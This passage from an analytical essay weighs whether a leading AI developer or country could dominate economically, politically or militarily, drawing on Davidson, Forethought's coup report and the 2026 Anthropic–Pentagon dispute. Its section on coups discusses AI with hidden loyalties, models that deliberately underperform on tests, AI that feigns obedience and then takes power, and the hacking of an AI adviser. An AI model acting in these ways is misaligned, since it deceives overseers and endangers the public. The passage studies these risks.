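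The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap ranged from 39% (three-month head start, slow capital) to 62% (24-month head start, fast capital). In every setting, the lead faded in 20% to 24% of runs. A longer head start therefore made the leader's eventual dominance more extreme but hardly changed whether the lead grew or faded.

These shares can't be read as probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters. Sytsma drew λx from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so it was positive in about five runs out of eight. A positive λx means that a technology gap makes itself larger, which in this model always makes the lead grow. Most of the growing leads therefore follow directly from the choice of range. There was also no evidence from which to estimate β and ρ, so Sytsma let each vary from 0 to 1. At the midpoints their product is 0.25,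 more than twice the largest value that λx × λz can take when both are negative. With different but equally defensible ranges, the lead might have faded in most runs.

The simulations are more useful for comparing causes. Sytsma uses a positive λx to represent an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement. About 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap had one. In 80 of the other 82, the main cause was the leader's spending on hardware. An intelligence explosion is therefore sufficient for a decisive economic advantage in this model but not necessary. However, only about one in eighteen of the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion reached a hundredfold gap.

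"Sufficient" also depends on a strong assumption. Sytsma set the upper limit for λx by assuming that only the leader had automated its AI research, that this made software progress four times as fast, and that a quarter of the speed-up remained after copying. The value then stays fixed for all 20 years. But the leads measured so far range from a few months to about a year, so a follower would probably automate its own research early in that period. The effect might not be the same if both sides go through an explosion, one slightly later than the other.

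### Early and late intervention

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. One policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies. The other, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented.

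| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

If there is no explosion, denial works well because the leader's growth depends on buying and using hardware. It does little against an explosion, partly because Sytsma modeled medium denial as lowering λx by only 0.04, which cannot stop an explosion if λx is 0.3.

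Acting early helps the follower most when there is an explosion. In that case, strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps if the follower acts early, roughly twice as many as if it waits for a fivefold gap. A shorter essay, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about ten years with an explosion and 14.5 years without one, although the fastest explosions produced that gap in three years. Because feedback compounds, a policy that would work against a leader twice as rich as the follower may fail against one five or ten times as rich.

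The United States, the current leader, restricts sales of chips to China. A follower could use the same policy against the leader only if it controlled a supply that the leader could not soon replace. It would also have to act while the gap was still small, when the evidence that the gap would keep growing was weakest.

### What the model leaves out

The model includes only two economies, so it leaves out allies of the follower and neutral countries that trade with both. It assumes that AI can replace human workers in any job, although Sytsma shows that weakening this assumption would not necessarily prevent dominance. It also assumes that the rate of catching up stays the same however large the gap becomes. If followers copied faster when there was more to copy, some of the leads that grow forever in the model would instead level off at a very large but finite size.

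Sytsma also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. The model therefore leaves out loss of control, which is one of the two harms at issue, and any economic cost of neglecting alignment. A leader that could not trust its AI might have to deploy it slowly, which would weaken the flywheel, or might deploy it anyway and lose control of it. The model can therefore help assess premise 2 but provides no evidence on premise 4.

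### Davidson's growth argument

In Sytsma's analysis, the leader starts with better AI, but Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), first considered countries that differ only in size. Their economies have recently doubled about every 30 years. If all countries grow at the same steady rate, a country with eight times another's output will always keep that eightfold lead.

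Davidson thinks that growth could speed up continuously once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would act as extra workers and produce more output to spend. He represents this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years and k is a constant. At any moment the growth rate is k times the country's current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 3 and 2, they begin by growing at 3% and 2% a year and then move apart:

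| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 3.3 | 2.25 |
| 30 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 33 | 300 | 5.9 | 51 |

The equation gives the larger country infinite output four months after year 33, so it must stop being accurate before then. Davidson uses it only to show the direction of the effect. His argument that the larger country could end up with over 99% of total output requires output to double every couple of years, and he thinks it could eventually double within weeks.

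In this example, the smaller country follows the same path as the larger one, always 16 years and eight months behind. It looks ever poorer only because the larger country grows so much in that time. If the larger country eventually reached some physical limit and stopped growing, the smaller one could still catch up.

Davidson accepts this but suggests that a leading country might prevent it by claiming most of the solar system's resources while it was far ahead and keeping them after its growth stopped. Those resources include nearly all of the Sun's energy, since less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources. If it could not, expanding into space would preserve its economic lead but not enlarge it.

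The premise that growth will speed up is disputed. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade ranging from 0.1% to 30%. If the contribution is near the bottom of that range, differences in economic size would change little.

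### Trade and alliances

Davidson's equation treats each country as a separate economy, but countries that trade freely grow more like a single one. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the other countries traded with each other but not with it, they would be the larger economy. With k at 0.01 again and starting outputs of 1 and 3, the American share would fall from 25% to below 5% in 30 years.

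A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson finds it plausible that AI could take the United States past half, since Britain's share rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%, between 1500 and 1900. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's would give the United States over 70%. But the comparison is weak, because Britain gained seven percentage points in four centuries and the United States would need 25 to reach half.

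An alliance could start closer to that threshold. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5% of world output. They would lose their majority if Australia, the smallest of them, left.

Members of such an alliance might also worry that their own allies would later leave them behind. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that the group might take the risk anyway, that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold it together, that AI might help its members make binding promises, or that a government could stop part of its own country from breaking away. He finds ideology and government power the most convincing. Government power would reassure people within one country, but it would not help an alliance of independent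 states, the only kind of group that has a majority today.

No country is self-sufficient. ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines essential for producing advanced chips, and the United States would have to rediscover its methods if trade stopped. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut output to a third everywhere. A country that had more than half of world output before the break would still have more than half afterwards, and with output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

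This reply works only if both sides lose in the same proportion. Suppose world output is 100 and the leader produces 60. If the leader loses two-thirds of its output and the others lose one-third of theirs, the leader falls to 20 and the others to about 27, so the leader no longer has a majority. A leader whose growth depends on imported chip-making equipment could easily suffer the greater proportional loss.

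### Copying the leader

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that rivals could catch up by copying the leader's technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that others had already developed. Companies can keep a research method secret, but it's hard to see how they could sell robots around the world and stop rivals from taking one apart to copy it.

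Davidson also expects most new factories to be outside the leading country, because most of the world's workers, machines and raw materials are there. In his example, American AI shows German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories. If several American companies offer equally good AI, they have to compete on price, and the German manufacturers may keep most of the profit. A single company with such AI can charge a monopoly price and keep most of the profit itself. Either way, the factories are in Germany, where local engineers can learn from them and the government can tax them.

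Each sale benefits the American company that makes it but reduces the country's share of future world output. The government could ban such sales, but a ban would make Americans poorer in the short run and shut out friendly democracies. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks an American-led alliance is most likely to make that effort, by extending today's chip controls against authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power might also attempt it.

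American policy is at best a partial move in this direction. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* discusses whether AI could separate rich and poor countries as the Industrial Revolution did, but it describes a strategy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Exports could bring American companies large profits and make other countries depend on them, but they would also give those countries the AI that Davidson expects them to use to catch up.

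In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo argued that copying would be far too slow to matter. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times as fast, he wrote, engineers elsewhere would still need months to understand a new product, which would be obsolete by then. Spying would also become harder once AI systems had replaced the people who know a company's secrets. Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing does, since the engineers would have AI too and would start with more clues.

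Kokotajlo and Davidson turned out to be imagining different followers. Kokotajlo meant people without advanced AI trying to copy a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Davidson meant Europeans using Chinese AI six months behind the best, or buying American AI. The difference matters because a lead shrinks in calendar time if everyone's progress speeds up together, as Kokotajlo had admitted about his own 2019 argument. His reply to Davidson avoids this problem only if the followers do not speed up much.

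Davidson then conceded that copying could well be too slow in a very rapid intelligence explosion, where he estimated that being six months behind might be like having a millionth of the leader's effective computing power. But software cannot improve forever. Once the leader's progress slowed, followers would obtain AI about as good, and if building robots and factories took many more years, they would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected the leader to own over half of the world's useful productive assets by then. He thought even a country as small as Israel could do this with a six-month lead. But he withdrew one version of the example, in which the United States had more than ten times Israel's computing power, because the Americans would catch up too quickly.

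Both positions depend on how fast robots and factories can multiply compared with how long the leader's AI stays ahead. There is evidence that followers copy AI models within months, but Kokotajlo's timetable is much more speculative because nobody has built an economy of self-replicating robots.

### Could one company do it?

A company has no territory, army or police. Its data centres and factories are always on land that some government controls, and it pays taxes instead of collecting them. It relies on courts to protect its property, including the courts of the countries it would be overtaking. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Paul Christiano has accepted that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think this plausible for a corporation.

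But a company is better than a country at acting as a unit. If an American firm sells advanced AI to a German manufacturer, the firm keeps the profit and the United States bears the long-term loss. If one company has all the best AI, it bears that loss itself and has a reason to refuse the sale. Davidson therefore thinks copying would be less of a problem for a company trying to outgrow the world than for a country.

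Sytsma's feedback loops would also work differently for a company. A company can spend most of its revenue on chips, while even a country at war can spend only part of its income on them, so the hardware loop could be stronger. But its researchers can move to a nearby competitor, and its competitors can often buy from the same chip makers, so its advantages may fade faster than a country's. Investors can also fund a promising follower that has little revenue. Sytsma assumes competitive markets, so the model leaves out monopoly pricing, one of the main ways a leading company could pull ahead.

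The price a leader can charge depends on how much more its AI is worth to the customer than the next best AI. Suppose a factory would gain $10 million a year from the leader's AI and $8 million from a follower's. The leader can charge at most $2 million more than the follower does. If its lead grows until the follower's AI is worth only $3 million to the factory, it can charge up to $7 million more. A lead of many months therefore lets the leader charge much more to customers who need the best AI, but only a little more to those whose work the older AI already does well.

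The leader could also keep its best AI for its own use. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo expected a company with superintelligence to do this and to sell its second-best AI, which would still be far better than anything its competitors had. The company would earn income without giving customers the means to catch up. This would work only while the gap was large, because a leader a few months ahead would have to sell something close to its best model or lose customers to competitors.

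In an appendix, Davidson described how such a company might outgrow the rest of the world. It would first gain a monopoly on the most advanced AI by automating its research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for favourable regulation or sabotage its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's mental work, measured by quality as well as quantity. But mental work alone doesn't produce food, buildings or chips, so the company would also need more than half of the world's productive physical assets. These are worth about $400 trillion, far too much for it to buy.

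The company would therefore have to build most of them. Davidson supposed that it acquires $1 trillion of robots and factories and has nine months before a competitor's AI catches up. If these assets copy themselves once a month, their value doubles nine times, to $512 trillion. If they double once a year, as he estimated for the period just after AI matches humans at all work, they reach only about $1.7 trillion. With a lead of six months, which is closer to those measured so far, they would need to double about every three weeks to reach $512 trillion.

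Davidson acknowledged that even the first $1 trillion is a generous assumption. Anthropic would take about 25 years to spend that much on computing at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. A monopolist with far better AI could raise the money sooner, but it would need suppliers able to deliver $1 trillion of equipment almost at once.

Some of those suppliers could demand a large share of the gains. In the discussion with Kokotajlo, Davidson pointed out that ASML could wait six months and deal with a follower. Kokotajlo answered that the leading company could buy ASML, hire away its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson doubted that this would save enough time, because ASML's factories contain many years' worth of its suppliers' output. Kokotajlo's strongest argument, in Davidson's view, was that ASML would lose its bargaining power if the leader could keep its monopoly for years.

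Davidson originally thought it plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. He later raised his estimate somewhat, because the company could begin its industrial expansion after its AI had improved well beyond human level, when robots might multiply faster. This revision is reasonable, but the plan still requires both an extraordinary lead in AI and robots unlike any that exist.

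The company would also need a government willing to let this happen. Factories are much harder to hide than a new model, and a company whose industrial capacity doubled every month would soon be able to produce weapons on a scale that no state could ignore. Davidson expects governments to have very strong national security reasons to intervene. They could tax the company, break it up or take it over long before it owned half the world's productive assets, unless it already had enough political influence to stop them.

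## How the people who control a leading developer could gain political power

A government can tax a company, break it up or take it over only if officials, police and soldiers carry out its orders. Anyone who wanted to seize power would need them too. A president who cancelled an election, for example, would need officials to announce the cancellation, police to clear the streets and an army that stayed loyal, and each of these groups could refuse. Advanced AI could weaken this check by doing the work of officials, police and soldiers.

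Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how that might happen. The paper is about future AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. Such AI would outperform top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computer systems, and it would control robots that could replace soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that by 2030 a company could afford to run millions or billions of copies, if AI needs no more computation than a human brain does for the same work. Robots may take longer, because none can yet match people at all physical tasks. The paper cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production could cut to less than $1.

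People who used military robots to stage a coup would not have to replace a whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, but robots would act with that loyalty only if someone designed them to.

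Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI workers that openly obey one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that help someone seize power.

### AI workers that obey one leader

A human official who receives an illegal order can delay it, leak it or resign. A leader who replaced officials with obedient AI would no longer face that resistance. Soldiers also decide individually, so an order may fail because some refuse. Copies of one AI model are likely to react the same way, so if one accepts an illegal order, most of the others probably will too.

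Forethought thinks AI systems are unlikely to be slavishly obedient by default, because they would get a lot of scrutiny, especially in the military. It is more worried about compromises that seem reasonable at the time. In one of its scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which comes first. In another, a developer's AI engineers carry out any legal instruction, including those that could prepare the way for a coup, because managers think stricter ethical limits would hurt productivity.

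Better rules are hard to write because leaders have legitimate authority. If a president and a court disagree about whether an order is lawful, the robots need a way to decide which to obey. The rules would also have to let robots refuse to take part in a coup without making them refuse valid orders so often that they are of little use to an army.

This risk does not require any developer to have a large lead, since a president could buy obedient AI from any of several equally good companies. Close competition may even make the problem worse, because a country that fears a rival is more likely to deploy military AI before deciding whom the AI should obey. A country with a comfortable lead would have more time to decide.

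The AI might also be only pretending to obey. Forethought points out that someone could use such a system to stage a successful coup and then lose power to it. In that case, human misuse of power would lead to loss of control.

### Hidden loyalties

AI could also work secretly for someone other than the institution that uses it. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading developer is the most likely beneficiary, although an official, a senior employee or a foreign state could also try this. A government would install the AI itself without knowing whom it served, so the executive would not need to persuade the government to hand over power.

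Researchers have trained demonstration models to conceal their goals, but in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover. It also thought it would be very hard to build a hidden loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues finding out. But more advanced systems might conceal their aims better, and if AI did most of the development work, there would be fewer colleagues to notice. Detection methods will improve too, though nobody knows whether they will improve faster than concealment.

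A large lead would make a hidden loyalty harder to detect. Auditors will probably need AI to help them examine AI, and a model two years behind the leader's may not be capable enough to find a loyalty hidden in the leader's model. If a competitor is only a month behind, auditors can use the competitor's model, which the leader's executives do not control. A lead would also make a hidden loyalty more harmful, because more ministries and armed forces would want the same company's AI. Even without a lead, a developer could prevent detection by refusing auditors access to its training data and the inner workings of its models.

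### Exclusive access to powerful AI

If everyone has equally good AI, someone who uses AI strategists and hackers to seize power faces opponents who are just as capable. The danger of a power grab is greater when a few people have much better AI than everyone else, which could happen if one developer gets far ahead or if a few people inside a developer keep its best AI for themselves.

Forethought expects fewer companies to stay at the frontier as training becomes more expensive and AI speeds up research. Governments might also merge projects for security reasons, and Forethought thinks this could give the merged project a lead of many years. No lead measured so far is close to that long.

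Many researchers at a leading developer currently need its best models to do their jobs. If AI replaced those researchers, only a handful of executives might still have access. Forethought also thinks a chief executive could demand a version of the model without safeguards or monitoring, perhaps citing productivity, and that employees would struggle to prevent this.

An executive could do this without a lead over other developers, but the advantage would be much smaller. If a competitor had equally good AI, the executive would be ahead of the company's own staff and the public but not of the competitor or its customers. Faster progress would widen the gap with the public. If progress became ten times as fast, a four-month delay before a model's release would put the public 40 months behind, measured at the old pace.

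Recent work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, shows how a few people can come to share an important capability. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google had made similar but lesser progress. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. They and the American government kept this secret for months. No company had the capability to itself, though one might have if it had been two years ahead.

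The table shows how far each risk depends on a large lead.

| Risk | Can it arise without a large lead? | What a large lead adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI in government or the military openly obeys one leader | Yes, and military rivalry may make it more likely | The government may have only one possible supplier |
| AI has a hidden loyalty | Yes | Auditors have weaker tools, and more institutions use the same AI |
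| A few executives control their company's best AI | Yes | Nobody outside the company has AI that can match it |
| One developer has far better AI than all others | No | The lead is itself the risk |

### Lawful routes to power

A leading developer could gain a great deal of influence without a coup, most simply by lobbying. Besides seeking restrictions on its competitors, it could use its AI to draft bills, find gaps in existing laws and prepare a separate argument for every legislator. Its competitors can lobby too, and if their AI is nearly as good, they can check the leader's claims and answer them. This would be harder if the leader had a much more capable AI and a monopolist's profits.

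Lobbying is legal, so it is difficult to say when it becomes a power grab. Forethought notes that some steps towards a coup look like ordinary lobbying, and that a pattern may show only across many sessions of AI use. Executives might be the only people in the company who can see all those sessions.

A government can also become dependent on one supplier. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave itself six months to stop using Claude. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) summarises BBC reporting on what followed. In September officials said they had moved about 90% of classified work to other systems, but several sources said the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. A former defence official told the BBC that removing such deeply integrated software was painful.

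But the department found replacements, because other companies had models good enough for the work. If Anthropic had been two years ahead, the department would have had to choose between keeping Claude and accepting a much less capable system.

A supplier may have limited control over AI it has already delivered. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down the models it has supplied to the department, or see what staff ask them. It can only refuse to supply the next version. At today's pace of improvement, a customer could manage without an update for six months, but the threat to withhold one would be much more powerful if AI were improving ten times as fast. A hidden loyalty in the model would be even more dangerous, because it could operate after delivery without the supplier's help.

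A government could also come to depend on a leading developer for revenue. Political scientists use the term "resource curse" for the tendency of governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue to become less accountable to their citizens. Forethought suggests that taxes on AI companies could have the same effect. If most of that revenue came from one company, the government would also have a strong reason not to break it up.

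Finally, people ask AI systems for news summaries and advice, so a developer could influence what they believe. As a made-up example, suppose 40% of voters in an election use the same assistant, and subtle changes in its answers persuade one in fifty of them to switch from one candidate to the other. That moves 0.8% of all votes and changes the gap between the candidates by 1.6 percentage points, enough to decide a close election. Nobody knows whether a company could do this unnoticed. The risk also depends on how many people use the assistant, which is different from how capable it is. A lead in capability increases the risk mainly by leaving users without an equally good assistant to check its answers against.

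Forethought describes a more extreme version in which most military officers rely on the same AI adviser because it is better than the others. Plotters hack it to tell all the officers at once that a coup already has broad support. Coups often succeed because potential opponents think resistance is pointless. If officers used several independent advisers, the plotters would have to hack most of them.

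### Could the government stop a leading developer?

AI companies have no armies or police, so even one with a large lead might have to obey its government. The American government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 supports this objection but also shows some of its limits.

The Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and argued that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company on 24 February that the department had many other vendors. He gave it three days to agree, or he would either bar it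 from defence work as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, which might have let the government force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company. Six months later the California court ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government.

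That did not end the dispute, because Anthropic had also gone to the federal appeals court in Washington to challenge a designation made under a different law. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that this court upheld the Pentagon's decision on 25 September and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October. The case was still open in November. The panel had split two to one, and Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The Pentagon has stopped using Claude and moved to other models, as BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in October.

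The dispute shows that a government can seriously harm a leading developer before the courts decide whether it may do so. But Hegseth's threat to exclude Anthropic was credible largely because Anthropic's competitors were close behind. Other parts of the government were reluctant to give up Anthropic's best model, Mythos. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American code-breaking and electronic spying, had begun deploying it by April.

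The government would lose much more by excluding a company with a large lead, but it could still force the company to cooperate, which would pass the power that came with the lead to politicians and officials. This would not necessarily make a coup less likely, since Forethought names heads of state and military officials, alongside the leaders of AI projects, as the people most likely to stage one. A company's ability to refuse some government demands may prevent a president from misusing AI, but misuse by a company executive may be prevented if the government can overrule companies.

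People disagree about which of these dangers the Anthropic case illustrates. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. This is a reasonable concern about any supplier an army cannot replace. But Anthropic's restrictions were only contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing, and it had repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

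The appeals judges were more concerned about the technology itself. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If so, excluding one company does little to protect the military from hidden loyalties, because its replacements are just as hard to inspect.

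The government has other ways to control developers. It restricted two other Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

The government's influence over the cryptography research is less clear. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work, but that it was unclear whether all of them had. Two days later, the NSA pushed back on reports that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The companies' joint statement announced no pause, but they did consult the government about what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the research,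 according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

Whatever the NSA asked for, it could respond because the companies had told it what they had found. Executives planning to seize power would keep such findings secret. The government's coercive power is therefore a good safeguard against a developer only if officials can find out what the developer's unreleased AI can do. A large lead makes this harder because officials have no comparable model to test that AI against.

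### Could rivals sabotage the leader?

Other countries might act even if the leader's own government did not. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival gain sole control of superintelligence. It would use cyberattacks or, if those failed, physical attacks on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, no country could use a lead to dominate the others, because trying to do so would provoke an attack.

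But a rival has to notice the danger in time. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not a better algorithm running inside it. Forethought points out that in 2025 developers did not have to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally, and that a model with a hidden loyalty could deliberately do badly on tests. Spies might still find out. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials feared China could steal the cryptography research, and a state that stole such research could also use it to judge how far ahead the leader was.

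Sabotage would also have to do enough damage to slow the leader substantially. By Greenblatt's rough formula for research speed, a company that lost half its chips would still do research at about 73% of its former speed if its researchers remained as productive. If AI did most of the research, the slowdown would be greater, because fewer copies of the AI could run. Repeated attacks could slow the leader much more, but each would increase the risk of war. A country that bombed an American data centre would have to expect retaliation, perhaps with weapons that the leader's AI had helped design.

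Deterrence therefore seems more likely to work while the leader is only slightly ahead. As the lead grows, rivals have more reason to attack but may be less able to succeed, especially with cyberattacks, which the leader's AI would defend against. The leader could also attack its rivals first.

Foreign sabotage would do little to prevent a coup inside the leading country. A rival state might not know that executives or officials were plotting one, and might not mind if the coup produced a government willing to make a deal with the rival.

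### Could employees refuse or report a plot?

A developer's employees are better placed than foreign spies to notice a plot, and at present its leaders cannot do without them. The protection they provide depends on how many people a plot needs. Suppose each participant has a 5% chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others. A plot with five participants stays secret 77% of the time, one with 20 stays secret 36% of the time, and one with 100 almost never does. These figures somewhat overstate the protection, because plotters would choose people they trusted and might hide the purpose of the work from others. Even so, a plot becomes much less likely to be exposed when AI replaces most of the people it would otherwise need.

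The Anthropic dispute provides some evidence that employees act on their own judgement. In March 2026, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in the appeals court supporting Anthropic, a competitor of their own companies. That month, a news site also published what it described as an internal memo from Amodei to Anthropic's staff, less than a week after the memo's date. Executives evidently cannot count on employees to keep quiet. But neither event shows that employees would resist an attempt by their own managers to seize power, and resisting would probably carry greater personal risks.

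Employees can object only to what they know about. They might know that a chief executive has unusual access to a powerful model without knowing what the executive asks it to do. They may also believe the official explanation for the secrecy, since secrecy about dangerous capabilities is often justified. The companies that restricted access to their cryptography research had good reason, but similar restrictions could hide a plot.

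This objection is strong while people still direct most AI research, as they did in 2026. It would be much weaker if a developer gained its lead by automating that research, because the employees who might have reported a plot would no longer be doing the work. The AI systems that replaced them could refuse to take part if the developer had trained them to refuse illegal orders and executives could not secretly change that training.

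### How large a military lead would decide a war

If these checks failed, a developer or the government that controlled it might try to dominate other countries by force. Leopold Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 to estimate how large a lead this would require. The American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, although Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and the coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. It suffered 292 deaths, while Iraq suffered an estimated 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributed this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft.

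He suggested that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. He thought a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very rapidly.

A one-year lead would equal 20 to 30 years of normal military progress only if military technology advanced 20 to 30 times as fast as normal. With a seven-month lead, the average gap between American and Chinese models, it would have to advance about 34 to 51 times as fast. These figures assume that the follower stays the same number of months behind. If shared discoveries and better AI help the follower catch up sooner, as in Kokotajlo's revised argument, military technology would have to advance even faster.

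The comparison has other weaknesses. Besides better technology, the coalition had better-trained troops, and it had bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground war. It had already built its weapons and taught soldiers to use them, whereas a developer with a two-year lead in AI might have excellent designs but no factories to produce them. Building those factories would use up months of the lead. Software is quicker to deploy, so a sudden advantage is more plausible in cyberattacks than in tanks or missiles.

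Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence by locating submarines and mobile launchers, sending swarms of tiny drones to disable them, and improving missile defence. As an example of effective missile defence, he cited an Iranian attack on Israel in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1% could have destroyed three cities. To attack a nuclear power safely, a leader would need almost perfect defences and would have to be confident in them without a realistic test.

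A decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense would also require the leader to control its defeated rivals and prevent them from recovering. The Gulf War provides no evidence that a 20-to-30-year lead in weapons is enough for that. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but did not try to occupy Iraq, and Saddam Hussein remained in power until 2003.

A coup inside the leading country could require much less than defeating a foreign army or surviving a nuclear attack. The plotters might need only the equivalent of a few battalions and a way to keep the rest of the armed forces from intervening. If the country's army relied on robots that openly or secretly obeyed the plotters, they could seize power without any lead over foreign militaries.

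## Whether a leader would choose to dominate

Premise 3 is that the people in control of a developer with the means to seize power would try to do so. This is hard to test because no developer has yet had a lead large enough to make domination a realistic option. The evidence consists of arguments about motives, one historical case in which a country briefly had a monopoly on an extraordinary weapon, and the record of AI developers' fights over control of their own companies.

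Premise 3 could hold even if most AI executives had no interest in domination. It is enough for one group to try to dominate while it controls the leading developer and the lead lasts. Control can change hands, and if four groups held it in succession, each with a 5% chance of trying, the chance that at least one tried would be about 19%.

### Four motives

The simplest motive is ambition. Few people run a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter without wanting to be in charge, and a company that seems likely to become very powerful will attract others who want power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified that leaders rarely give up power over a successful company, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. But running a company is very different from ruling a country. A leading developer's executives would gain wealth and influence lawfully, and they could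 lose both, along with their freedom, if they attempted a coup and failed. That risk would deter them less if AI made success nearly certain.

Two developers may both try to dominate because each fears the other will, even if both would prefer that nobody did. Altman used similar reasoning about building AI in an email to Elon Musk in May 2015, before they founded OpenAI. He doubted that humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He also suggested that the technology should belong to the world through a nonprofit, so wanting to build it first did not mean he wanted to dominate.

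The argument that fear would drive a leader to dominate is weakest here, because the leader could stop a rival from dominating it by building defences or negotiating limits that both sides can check. A leader two years ahead also has less to fear than one two months ahead. However, a leader that expects to lose its lead may decide to dominate while it still can. This motive should therefore be strongest in a leader with a large lead that it believes is temporary.

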